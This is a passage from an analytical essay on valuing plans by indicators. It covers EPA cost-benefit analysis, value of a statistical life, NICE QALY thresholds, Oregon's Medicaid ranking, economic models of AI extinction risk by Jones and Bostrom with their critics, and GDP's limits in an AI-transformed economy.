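The error of logic also becomes harder to notice, because "we read the whole plan and found nothing wrong" sounds diligent, while "we can't measure it, so it doesn't matter" is plainly a bad argument. How reassuring a clean review is depends on how likely the panel was to notice a serious harm. Suppose a plan has a 50 per cent chance of containing one, and the panel never raises a false alarm. If the panel would spot a real harm nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. If it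 would spot a harm only once in ten times, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent.

Being unable to picture the outcome also weakens the measured evidence, because the numbers are harder to check. Anyone who knows what soldiers carry can see that 748 weapons is suspiciously few for 10,899 bodies. A reviewer has no comparable way to check an average satisfaction of 8.1 among people whose medicine alters their moods.

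The panel cannot simply treat everything it is unable to picture as a point against the plan. Nobody can fully picture year fifty without the plan either, though it would probably be closer to the present, and a rule against any possible unnamed harm would exclude that future too. The panel can favour plans that later panels could stop. Once the first stage is under way, it can also ask people living under the plan to describe what they have gained and lost in their own words, before anyone asks them for a score.

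## Cost-benefit analysis, QALYs and the value of a statistical life in government

Regulators and health agencies routinely judge plans by formula, and do so more openly than the American command did in Vietnam. They publish their methods, so critics can redo the calculations. Most of the effects are also familiar, such as asthma attacks and hospital stays, so judging by indicators should work here if it works anywhere.

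### One regulation, step by step

In November 2024 the EPA proposed stricter limits on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, which mostly generate electricity or push gas through pipelines. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, which harm people's lungs and hearts. The agency set out the costs and benefits in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024).

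The EPA first used recent construction to forecast 47 new turbines a year, 22 of which would cost more to build or run because of the rule. It expected the rule to cut emissions by 198 tons in 2027 and 2,659 tons in 2032.

Next the EPA put a money value on each ton, using health studies to estimate how many deaths and illnesses a ton causes and then pricing each one. Deaths make up 98 per cent of the value for fine particles, so that value depends almost entirely on the VSL. The EPA used a VSL of $12.8 million in 2022 prices, the average from 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991. On the lower of its two estimates, a ton emitted in 2032 does about $19,750 of harm through fine particles. Avoiding 2,659 tons is therefore worth about $53 million, and adding the benefit from ozone brings the total for that year to $67 million.

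The EPA then discounted later benefits, counting them for less than immediate ones. At 2 per cent a year, $67 million in 2032 is worth 67 / 1.02⁸, or about $57 million, in 2024. Adding up all the years gives $195 million. Finally, the EPA subtracted the costs. These include some harm to health, because the equipment sprays ammonia into the exhaust and the ammonia that escapes forms fine particles too. In millions of dollars, rounded:

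| | Lower health estimate | Higher health estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of less nitrogen oxide | 195 | 674 |
| Cost of equipment and running it | −166 | −166 |
| Harm from extra ammonia and carbon dioxide | −88 | −169 |
| Net benefit | −59 | 340 |

The rule therefore has a net cost of $59 million or a net benefit of $340 million, depending on which studies of pollution and death one believes. An official can't tell from the table which figure is right, but can see that the health studies affect the result more than the engineering does. The EPA also improvised a good deal. It had no time to model pollution from turbines, so it borrowed its values per ton from industrial boilers. It chose boilers partly because their chimneys are closer in height to turbine chimneys than power station chimneys are, and an outsider can check whether that is reasonable.

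Other agencies use different VSLs. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) currently uses $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026). DOT starts from a 2012 value of $9.1 million, which came from studies of how much more people earn in riskier jobs, and adjusts it each year for prices and real incomes.

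### When an effect has no price

The EPA finalised a heavily revised turbine rule on 9 January 2026, according to its fact sheet, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). Only about 3 of 44 new turbines a year would face extra costs, and one efficient type of large turbine got a looser limit. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency also said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It would still count tons of emissions, and might return to money values once it trusted the models.

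The appraisal therefore states industry's savings in dollars, between $34 million and $87 million at a 3 per cent discount rate, and describes early deaths and asthma in words. The same mixture of numbers and words changed people's choices in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

Removing figures from only one side of the comparison seems worse than leaving uncertain figures on both. The EPA's reason was that its old estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", and its own 2024 appraisal gives this some support. The appraisal cites a test in which the value-per-ton method came within 30 per cent of full modelling for four policies and within 60 per cent for a fifth, and was less accurate for nitrogen oxides than for some other pollutants.

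*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, criticises the new appraisal for looking only at industry's costs. The EPA also measured those costs over inconsistent periods, counting the extra running costs of cleaner turbines only up to 2032 but the fuel savings from efficient turbines over their full thirty years.

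The missing health figure could have mattered. Summed over 2027 to 2032, the EPA's yearly forecasts show that the final rule could lower nitrogen oxide emissions by 765 tons or raise them by 220 tons, depending on how many efficient turbines companies build. The 2024 appraisal implies that avoiding a ton of emissions is worth roughly $25,000 or $87,000. At the higher value, the health effect ranges from a gain of about $67 million to a loss of about $19 million before discounting. Either amount is significant compared with the savings, and readers could not estimate it from a paragraph about asthma.

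The change will matter more for other rules, because reductions in fine particles and ozone have accounted for most of the monetised benefits of many air regulations. Jeff Holmstead, a former head of the EPA's air office, told NPR that agencies must consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule specifies how (reported by his law firm, Bracewell, 2026). Officials may still give weight to an effect that has no monetary value, but they can more easily overlook it, and so commit the McNamara fallacy, when they see only the monetary total.

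The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, recommends break-even analysis in such cases, in which officials ask how large the unpriced benefit would have to be to justify the cost. With a VSL of $12.8 million, a rule that costs $166 million breaks even if it prevents about 13 deaths, and a doctor or epidemiologist may be able to say whether that is plausible. The panel could likewise ask how bad the plan's new courts would have to be to cancel out the gains in income and lifespan, but it would then need some idea of how bad they might be.

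### The price of a healthy year

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses medicines for England's health service, uses something closer to a threshold. It divides a medicine's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings, compared with current treatment. A drug that costs £13,200 more per patient and adds 0.4 QALYs costs £33,000 per QALY. For many years NICE normally accepted medicines that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so it would probably have rejected this one. On 1 December 2025 the government announced that the range would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 (NICE, 2025). The new range took effect in April 2026 (NICE, 2026), and the same drug now falls within it on the same evidence.

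In NICE's own slides, the change appears as part of a trade deal with the United States and an industrial strategy to support drug companies. Nobody had discovered that a year of health was worth more. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. It also argues, reasonably, that the government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*, the government also proposed letting ministers direct NICE to use a particular threshold. A formula of this kind puts much of the political judgement into one visible number, and whoever profits from approvals will want to change it. The panel's thresholds would attract the same pressure.

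The health weights behind a QALY also start with people's judgements. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Members of the public judge how good or bad combinations of these ratings would be, and a statistical model turns their answers into weights, as NICE explains. This works tolerably well because most people can imagine having trouble walking. NICE's committees also hear from patients and doctors before they decide. For very rare diseases, they can accept treatments that cost up to £300,000 per QALY.

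### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to go further and rank almost all treatments by formula. In December 1987 a seven-year-old boy, Coby Howard, died after the state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, had stopped covering the bone marrow transplant he needed. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) describes the debate that followed. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued that thousands of Oregonians lacked even basic care. The state decided to rank treatments in public, and the legislature would then draw a line across the list and pay for everything above it.

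A commission of five doctors, four consumers, a nurse and a social worker made the list. It used weights from a survey of the public to estimate how much each treatment improved health, estimated how long the improvement lasted, and ranked treatments by cost per QALY. The first list, of about 2,000 procedures, came out in May 1990. It implied that the state might pay to cap teeth but not for emergency surgery for appendicitis, and the commission soon withdrew it.

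Part of the trouble was bad data. CancerNetwork reports that the commission's chairman, an accountant, expected to work quickly from computerised data until he found that most of the cost-effectiveness data did not exist. But good data can produce the same kind of ranking. Suppose a $40 crown relieves pain and so gains 0.08 QALYs a year for four years, or 0.32 QALYs at $125 each. An operation that costs $5,850 and saves a child's life, gaining 45 QALYs, costs $130 per QALY. The crown ranks higher, as the formula requires, because $5,850 would pay for 146 crowns and gain nearly 47 QALYs, but most people would still operate on the child.

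The commissioners may have noticed an error in the data, which better data would fix. Or they may have disagreed that enough relief from toothache can outweigh a life, which is an objection to adding up QALYs at all. The commission sorted treatments into broad categories, ranked the categories, and used its judgement to "move by hand" whatever still looked wrong. This dealt with both possible problems without establishing which one the commission had.

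By 1991 the list had 709 entries, starting with treatment for bacterial pneumonia and ending with treatment for babies born without brains or with reduced brains (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The federal health department rejected the plan in August 1992, mainly because it would have discriminated against disabled people (HHS, 1992). The commission then ranked the treatments again by the chance of death or disability with and without each one, but about 85 per cent of them hardly changed position. The federal government approved the new version in March 1993, and the plan began in February 1994.

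Oregon still ranks treatments by formula. The State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology* gives managing chronic disease a category weight of 75, and curing or slowing potentially fatal conditions, including appendicitis, a weight of 40. The lower weight for potentially fatal conditions looks odd, but the category is only one part of a treatment's score.

### Whether the panel could correct by hand

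The commissioners' intuition was useful because they all knew what appendicitis does to a healthy child and what a bad tooth feels like. They could see that the ranking was wrong before anyone knew why.

Their intuitions were less reliable about lives unlike their own. The quality weights came from a general survey in which many people judged disabilities they had never had. People with disabilities often rate their own lives higher than others expect. Intuition helped reveal the appendicitis error, but it may also have contributed to the bias that led to the federal rejection.

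A panel reviewing a fifty-year plan could judge some parts of it as Oregon's commissioners judged their list. For example, somebody would object if the plan closed every emergency ward. Members would also react strongly to the new courts, or to towns built around unknown kinds of work, but perhaps only because they were strange. To test this beforehand, someone could randomly swap a fifth of the entries in the plan's list of priorities for year fifty and ask members which version was the original. Oregon's commissioners would have done well on such a test. If the panel does no better than chance, it should not expect to improve the plan by moving entries by hand.

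### Objections and replies

Steven Kelman, a political scientist, argued in 1981 that an action can be right even when its costs exceed its benefits, for instance because it respects someone's rights. He also thought that pricing something can make people value it less. In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling added that decisions tend to leave out effects nobody can price. The EPA's 2026 appraisal illustrates this problem. They also argued that discounting gives less weight to deaths in the distant future. At 2 per cent a year, a death in year fifty counts for 37 per cent of a death today. At 7 per cent, one of the rates in the EPA appraisal, it counts for about 3 per cent, unless the analyst also raises the VSL as incomes grow.

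Sunstein replies that regulators who don't add up costs and benefits tend to follow whatever danger is in the news, and may spend heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one. He also argues that the VSL respects people's choices, since it is based on the money they accept for taking small risks in their own lives. Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, would still compare gains and losses but would weight each dollar by the recipient's income. If a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, an extra $1,000 does about ten times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $200,000. Adler's weights answer one serious objection, but analysts who use them must judge how much extra money improves people's wellbeing at each income.

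Disability advocates object to the QALY itself. A treatment that adds ten years of life gains 10 QALYs for someone in full health but only 6 for someone whose health has a weight of 0.6. An agency that ranks treatments by QALYs will put the disabled person's treatment lower, even if both people want to live just as much. One remedy is to count every added year of life as a full year and use the weights only for treatments that improve health. This removes the unfairness, but a life-saving treatment that restores full health then scores no higher than one that adds as many years but leaves the patient in constant pain.

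In *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, Payson, Dwyer and Payson question the wage studies behind many VSLs. These studies assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are, but regulators hire scientists to measure the dangers because workers don't know them. Poor workers may also take dangerous jobs for low pay because they have little choice. Payson and colleagues also argue that wage gaps understate the compensation workers need when employers hire fewer people as wages rise. Surveys that state the risk and ask people what they would pay avoid some of these problems. If an estimate is too low, that is a reason to raise the VSL, not to abandon it. The paper's objection to using a VSL for large risks is harder to answer.

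### Small changes to familiar lives

The VSL can't simply be scaled up to large risks. If it could, a VSL of $14.2 million would mean that people would accept a 50 per cent chance of death for $7.1 million, and few would. Regulators can reply that they never use the VSL for such gambles. EPA describes it as a measure for "small changes in mortality risk", and the turbine rule alters any one person's risk only slightly. That reply justifies using the VSL for the turbine rule, but not for a plan that changes nearly everything about people's lives.

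Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, set out the reason mathematically. They regard the VSL as sound for technical decisions, such as the safety features of public infrastructure, but stress that economists designed it for small changes. In their simple model a person has a yearly income x, a chance π of dying each year, and wellbeing u(x) in each year alive, and discounts the future at a rate ρ. Adding up all the years gives a lifetime wellbeing of

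U = u(x)(1 + ρ) / (ρ + π)

The VSL is the rate at which the person could swap income for safety and be no better or worse off:

VSL = −(∂U/∂π) / (∂U/∂x) = u(x) / [(ρ + π) u′(x)]

Every term on the right side of the formula describes the person's life now, including u′(x), which is how much one more dollar would add to their wellbeing. The formula gives the slope of a curve at one point, which is a good guide to the effect of small changes but can be a very bad one for large changes. The changes in the panel's plan are large. It multiplies income by nearly nine and adds 31 years to life expectancy, and its mood-altering medicine might change u itself.

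Regulators adjust the VSL as people get richer. EPA assumes that each 1 per cent rise in income raises by 0.4 per cent what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Applied to a rise in income from $40,000 to $350,000, this assumption would multiply the VSL by 8.75^0.4, or about 2.4, and raise it from $12.8 million to about $30 million. If willingness to pay rose in proportion to income instead, the VSL would be $112 million. The panel could make saving a life in year fifty worth nearly four times as much by changing that assumption. People who earn $350,000 today are a doubtful guide to which assumption is right, because they live in today's society rather than that of year fifty.

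Researchers can ask about large changes directly. Decerf and colleagues asked 20,000 people in seven countries about a drug that would lengthen their lives but leave their households in poverty, or on half their income. Typical answers implied that a year of life was worth no more than about two years in poverty. People have experienced poverty or at least seen it, but if the same question were about year fifty, respondents would have to value a life they can't picture.

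Another difficulty arises when a plan is large enough to change prices, because net benefit is calculated using only one set of them. Suppose the plan gives each household 900 more manufactured goods a year and takes away 60 days in the countryside. If a good and a day out each cost $10 now, the household gains $9,000 and loses $600. By year fifty, automated factories may have cut the price of a good to 10 cents, while crowding has raised the price of a day out to $50. At those prices, the household gains $90 and loses $3,000. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change could pass a related test and that, once the change had been made, undoing it could pass the same test.

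Using willingness to pay also assumes that people want much the same things before and after a policy takes effect. Analysts can assume this about a turbine rule, since cleaner air doesn't change how much people like clean air. The plan would change people's work, moods and upbringing, and probably their wants too. People today might pay $5,000 a year each to avoid living in the new towns, while those who grow up there might pay the same amount to keep them. Analysts would then value the towns as a cost if they used a survey taken now, but as a benefit if they used one taken in year fifty, and cost-benefit analysis gives the panel no way to decide which survey to use.

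## Economic models that put a value on AI futures

Economists and philosophers have nevertheless used similar tools to value whole futures. Several have asked how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits advanced AI might bring, measured in consumption or years of life. Nobody has approved a plan this way yet, but they state their assumptions, so readers can check how much their conclusions about a transformed world depend on the indicator.

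### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a much-cited model to examine how long society should keep using AI. He supposes that AI could raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year, compared with the 2 per cent the United States has averaged for 150 years, but that each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

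To compare AI's consumption gains with its risk to life, Jones expresses the value of a year of life in terms of consumption. He starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. This makes a year worth $250,000, and the ratio of that value to what an average American consumes in a year, v, is about 6. Another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and carries a 1 per cent chance of losing lives worth v, so it is worthwhile as long as v is below 10 / 1 = 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption then benefits them less, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

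How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones writes the wellbeing of a year with consumption c, counted in multiples of today's, as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster, and ū is a constant chosen to make v equal 6 today. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and v = 6 + log c. Consumption must then grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 per cent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 per cent. Society should then stop using the AI after four and a half years, by which time it has taken a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, v would already be too high and society should not use the AI at all. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up", and uses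 them to show how the answer changes.

With γ at 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite consumption, so no amount of wealth could make a year more than a sixth better than an average American's year now. With γ at 1 or below, wellbeing has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. Like Oregon's commissioners, he is partly judging the formula by whether its results look right.

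### Swapping consumption for years of life

In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If it survives, consumption grows at a rate g and people die at a yearly rate m. With γ at 2, adding up wellbeing over all future years gives

U = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

where 0.01 is the discount rate after allowing for births. Without AI, growth is 2 per cent and the death rate 1 per cent, which means a life expectancy of 100. U is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, U is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Adopting it is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 341.7 exceeds 325, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

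Jones then lets AI halve the death rate as well, doubling life expectancy to 200, and the acceptable risk jumps to 29 per cent. He reports longer lives only together with faster growth, but the same formula can separate them. With growth left at 2 per cent and the death rate halved, U is 466.7 − 28.6 = 438.1, and the acceptable risk is 25.8 per cent. Repeating this for other values of γ gives the largest acceptable chance of extinction, in per cent:

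| γ | Faster growth only | Longer lives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 28.3 | 57.2 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 25.8 | 29.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 25.4 | 26.5 |

Someone who judges AI by consumption could therefore accept a risk of 2 per cent or 35 per cent, depending on γ. Someone who judges it by length of life would accept about one in four whatever γ is. When γ is 2, switching from consumption to length of life raises the acceptable risk fivefold. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so the gains from longer life are not subject to the diminishing returns that limit the gains from wealth. But this also depends on the model's assumption that, apart from discounting, a person's 150th year counts for as much as their 30th.

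Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on the indicator chosen. Jones gives it more weight by lowering the discount rate in a case where AI makes consumption infinite. With γ at 2 and no change in lifespan, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 per cent, because there is more future to lose. With longer lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, partly because births stay constant, so fewer deaths mean more people, and all of them count.

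The panel could apply this formula to its own plan. Growth of 4.4 per cent instead of 2, and a life expectancy of 112 instead of 81, would justify up to an 18 per cent chance of killing everyone. The longer lifespan alone would justify 16 per cent, and the faster growth alone 3 per cent. The new courts and councils do not affect the result, because a democracy and a dictatorship with the same growth and death rates have the same U. The result also depends on a v of 6, which comes from people's choices about small risks.

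### Counting the years of people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets consumption aside and counts years of life. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent, they could expect about 1,400. With a chance x that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if

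(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If life afterwards were also twice as good, it would be 67 per cent.

Bostrom considers cases where life afterwards is twice or ten times as good. With γ at 2, Jones's formula allows it to be at most a sixth better, which would change the 67 per cent to 43 per cent. Neither Bostrom's multiples nor Jones's limit comes from evidence about what such a life would be like. Bostrom's model can't be calculated until someone chooses a quality weight, which represents what the reviewer of a transformed world cannot judge.

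Most of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but about 2.5 per cent of people die each year in the meantime. Suppose safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth every year. Bostrom's formula for the best date then implies launching once the risk has fallen to

(0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105) = 18.6 per cent

A continuous rate of 0.105 is equivalent to a fall of 10 per cent a year. The wait before launch is eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. In both cases, people would launch when the chance of killing everyone was still nearly one in five.

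The answers depend on assumptions about value as well as danger. If the risk is 50 per cent and no amount of work can reduce it, launching immediately is best in the basic model. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, never launching is best. If life after launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the numbers. He tentatively advises developing the capability quickly and then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before using it fully.

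### What critics wanted to count

In an early reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children or "a world which they understand". Bostrom answered that AI could explain the world better or enhance people's minds, and that most technology is already a black box to most people. Many people don't know how a phone works, but they can still picture living with one.

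Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Another reader tested how much the result depends on ignoring future generations by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this assumption lengthens the best wait from eight months to 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. People would still expect to live 1,008 years.

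Another objection was to judging risks by average life expectancy. A calculation that permits a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone would also permit killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

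The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He also guesses that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in return for a thousand years of life, though he cites no survey. Agreement would be hard to reach, because the models imply that people's interests differ. In Jones's model the poor should accept more risk than the rich, and in Bostrom's the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

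### Models that favour caution

Valuing AI futures by indicators does not always favour speed. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same $10 million value of life to argue for more spending on safety. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. After allowing for how effective the spending might be, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios.

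Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, rank scenarios ranging from abundance to extinction by human welfare. They find that if some extinction risk is unavoidable, a planner may prefer not to build AI that can do all human work. The result reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit as consumption grows, the same assumption that led Jones's planner to accept so much risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models private firms that ignore part of the risk their investments create for everyone. Under its assumptions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would raise human welfare.

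### Reasons for leaving things out

These authors give reasons for counting so little. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work and puts digital minds among the "arcane" questions, which he considers important but likely to obscure simpler points. In the forum discussion, he described his approach as divide and conquer, taking one part of a complicated ethics at a time. Jones gives future generations no weight in his main spending estimate because choosing a weight raises hard philosophical issues and the case for spending holds without counting future generations' welfare. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley give a political reason: democratic governments cannot base policy on giving full weight to future people, because doing so can require extreme sacrifices from those alive now.

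Leaving a factor out of a model is harmless if including it would only strengthen the conclusion, as with future generations in Jones's spending estimate. Leaving future people out of Bostrom's model does matter, because the reader's small allowance for them changed the best launch date by a decade.

Non-human minds could matter even more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes a parameter λ for whether AI agents' consumption for their own ends counts as welfare. That consumption is waste if λ is 0 and the legitimate consumption of humanity's successors if λ is 1. With λ at 1, a future could score well even if human consumption fell to nothing. We could not determine the right value of λ by measuring the economy.

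The models give the least detail about who governs and what people do all day. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls models like Jones's indispensable, but objects that measuring consumption, total wellbeing or survival leaves much of what makes a good life after AGI unspecified. Jones and Bostrom chose their measures for simplicity, and neither says he chose them because the future was impossible to picture. Growiec and Prettner come closer to giving that reason. They write that humanity does not know its own goals exactly, especially for futures with radically different technology, and so pursues imperfect proxies such as GDP per head and reported life satisfaction.

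### How company leaders describe success

Some leaders of AI companies describe success in similar terms. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years, and that human lifespan might then double to about 150. He described economic growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries as a dream scenario and perhaps a goal. The essay also discusses democracy, peace, work and meaning, but gives no comparable figures for them, so readers get a mixture of numbers and words, as the panel does from its summary page.

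Caveats can also get lost when others pass a result on. Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Kulveit expected people to cite it in favour of acceleration anyway. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised Bostrom's paper in issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

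## What GDP would show in an economy transformed by AI

Forecasts of growth at 10 or 20 per cent a year assume that GDP will still be meaningful after the economy has changed radically. Simon Kuznets was cautious about national income figures even for the economy of his own time. He planned and supervised the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), which gave Congress its first estimates of national income. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson 2025) quotes his warning that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income".

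GDP has some well-known gaps. It mostly counts what people buy, so cooking dinner adds to it in a restaurant but not at home. Conversable Economist (2017), an economics blog, put the value of household production at about 23 per cent of US GDP. A household robot that cooked as well as a restaurant could therefore lower GDP by replacing restaurant meals, even if people ate better.

GDP also leaves out the benefits of free goods. People took about 80 billion photographs in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the cost of each fell from 50 cents to nothing. GDP reflected the lost sales of film and cameras but not the extra pictures.

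GDP also includes what hospitals charge, but not how healthy people are. In 2007 France's GDP per person was 67 per cent of the US figure, yet France did better on other indicators. Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* uses this comparison to introduce a measure by Charles Jones and Peter Klenow that combines consumption with leisure, inequality and mortality.

### Faults that better statistics could mend

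Statisticians know how to reduce many of these errors. If a vacuum cleaner costs $10 more because its suction is better, they can estimate what buyers pay for suction and exclude that amount from inflation. *Cataloging Growth*, by Bäcker-Peral and Wittenbrink, applied this idea to 5.1 million listings from the catalogues of Sears, an American retailer. In 1922, $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress, and by 1928 it bought an ornate one made entirely of silk. After adjusting for such improvements, the paper found that Americans' real consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, or 4.2 per cent a year, according to City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026). Existing price indexes imply 10.3-fold growth, or 2.6 per cent a year.

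Erik Brynjolfsson's GDP-B project tries to value free goods by offering people money to give them up. Some of the offers are real, so participants have a reason to answer honestly. In one study, the typical American wanted about $38 to go without Facebook for a month. Counting Facebook this way would have raised measured US growth between 2003 and 2017 from 1.83 to 1.87 per cent a year. In more recent surveys, ChatGPT was worth $25 a month to the typical user, about the same as eating bananas. Together, 24 categories of digital services were worth about $900 a month to users beyond what they paid, or 18 per cent of average US income.

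When people demand a high price for giving something up, the price may partly reflect a habit they would rather not have. Brynjolfsson cites research that attributes 31 per cent of social media use to a lack of self-control. A plan that made people dependent on its services could therefore do well on GDP-B. His group also uses language models to simulate survey respondents, and the simulated respondents' typical valuations of Facebook matched those of real people. A planner could simulate the citizens of year fifty in the same way, but would have no real answers to check the results against.

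Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect AI to widen these gaps. In May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so most users bought nothing that GDP could record as consumption. GDP does count free services like Facebook through the advertising they sell, as a reader of City Journal's article pointed out, but advertising revenue is a poor guide to how much users benefit.

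AI can also improve a service without changing its price, and a standard price index would miss the improvement. It can also make some paid work unnecessary. If a chatbot correctly tells patients that they don't need a doctor, recorded output may fall even though nobody is worse off. Statisticians often value public services by what they cost to run, so if the plan's new courts heard the same cases just as well for a tenth of the cost, their measured output could fall by nine-tenths.

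### A fault of principle

The economist Philip Trammell argues that GDP would still have a serious fault if statisticians solved all these problems. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, starts from how they calculate real growth. Leaving aside saving, government and trade, it is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by that good's share of spending:

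g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the growth of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. If people spend 20 per cent of their money on bread, 1 per cent more bread adds 0.2 per cent to real consumption.

This average tracks welfare if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that people spend the same share of their budget on each good however rich they are. Shoppers buy each good until the benefit of a little more of it matches its price, so a good's share of spending shows how much a 1 per cent increase in it helps them. Under these conditions, real consumption always rises when people are better off, and the order in which goods grew doesn't matter.

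Real people do not have such preferences, since the rich spend a smaller share of their money on basic food than the poor do. To show what can go wrong, Trammell imagines an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. People have as much food as before, and the supply of performances grows 1 per cent a year once it is well established.

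Suppose c units of either good add c / (1 + c) to a person's wellbeing. One unit adds 0.5, and no amount can add more than 1. Prices follow the marginal benefit, 1 / (1 + c)², so food becomes very cheap as it becomes plentiful. The table starts in a year when each person has one unit of each good.

| | Food's share of spending | Growth with quartets | Growth without | Wellbeing with quartets | Wellbeing without |
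|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 50% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Year 50 | 24% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| Year 100 | 4% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.72 | 0.99 |

People are better off with quartets than without them in every year, yet measured growth falls towards 1 per cent because they spend a smaller and smaller share of their money on food, which is still the good that grows fastest.

Real consumption also depends on the route an economy takes, a fault known as path dependence. In this example, real consumption in year 100 is about 26 times its level just before the invention, but it would have been about 130 times that level if nobody had invented quartets. If the quartets then disappear, both worlds have the same amount of food and nothing else, yet real consumption in the world that lost them falls to less than a tenth of its original level. People there were spending nearly all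 their money on quartets, so losing them removes nearly all of measured consumption, whereas growth in food had counted for less and less over the century.

Adding more indicators to the formula doesn't remove the fault. The Human Development Index has the same fault because it includes income, and Jones and Klenow's measure has it because it includes consumption.

### Ranking countries and ranking futures

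Despite GDP's flaws, Trammell accepts that people should nearly always prefer a random life in a high-GDP country to one in a low-GDP country. Within one country, years and decades with higher GDP are usually better too. But a plan reviewer has to choose between possible futures of the same country, and GDP's success in those other comparisons does not show that it can rank these futures.

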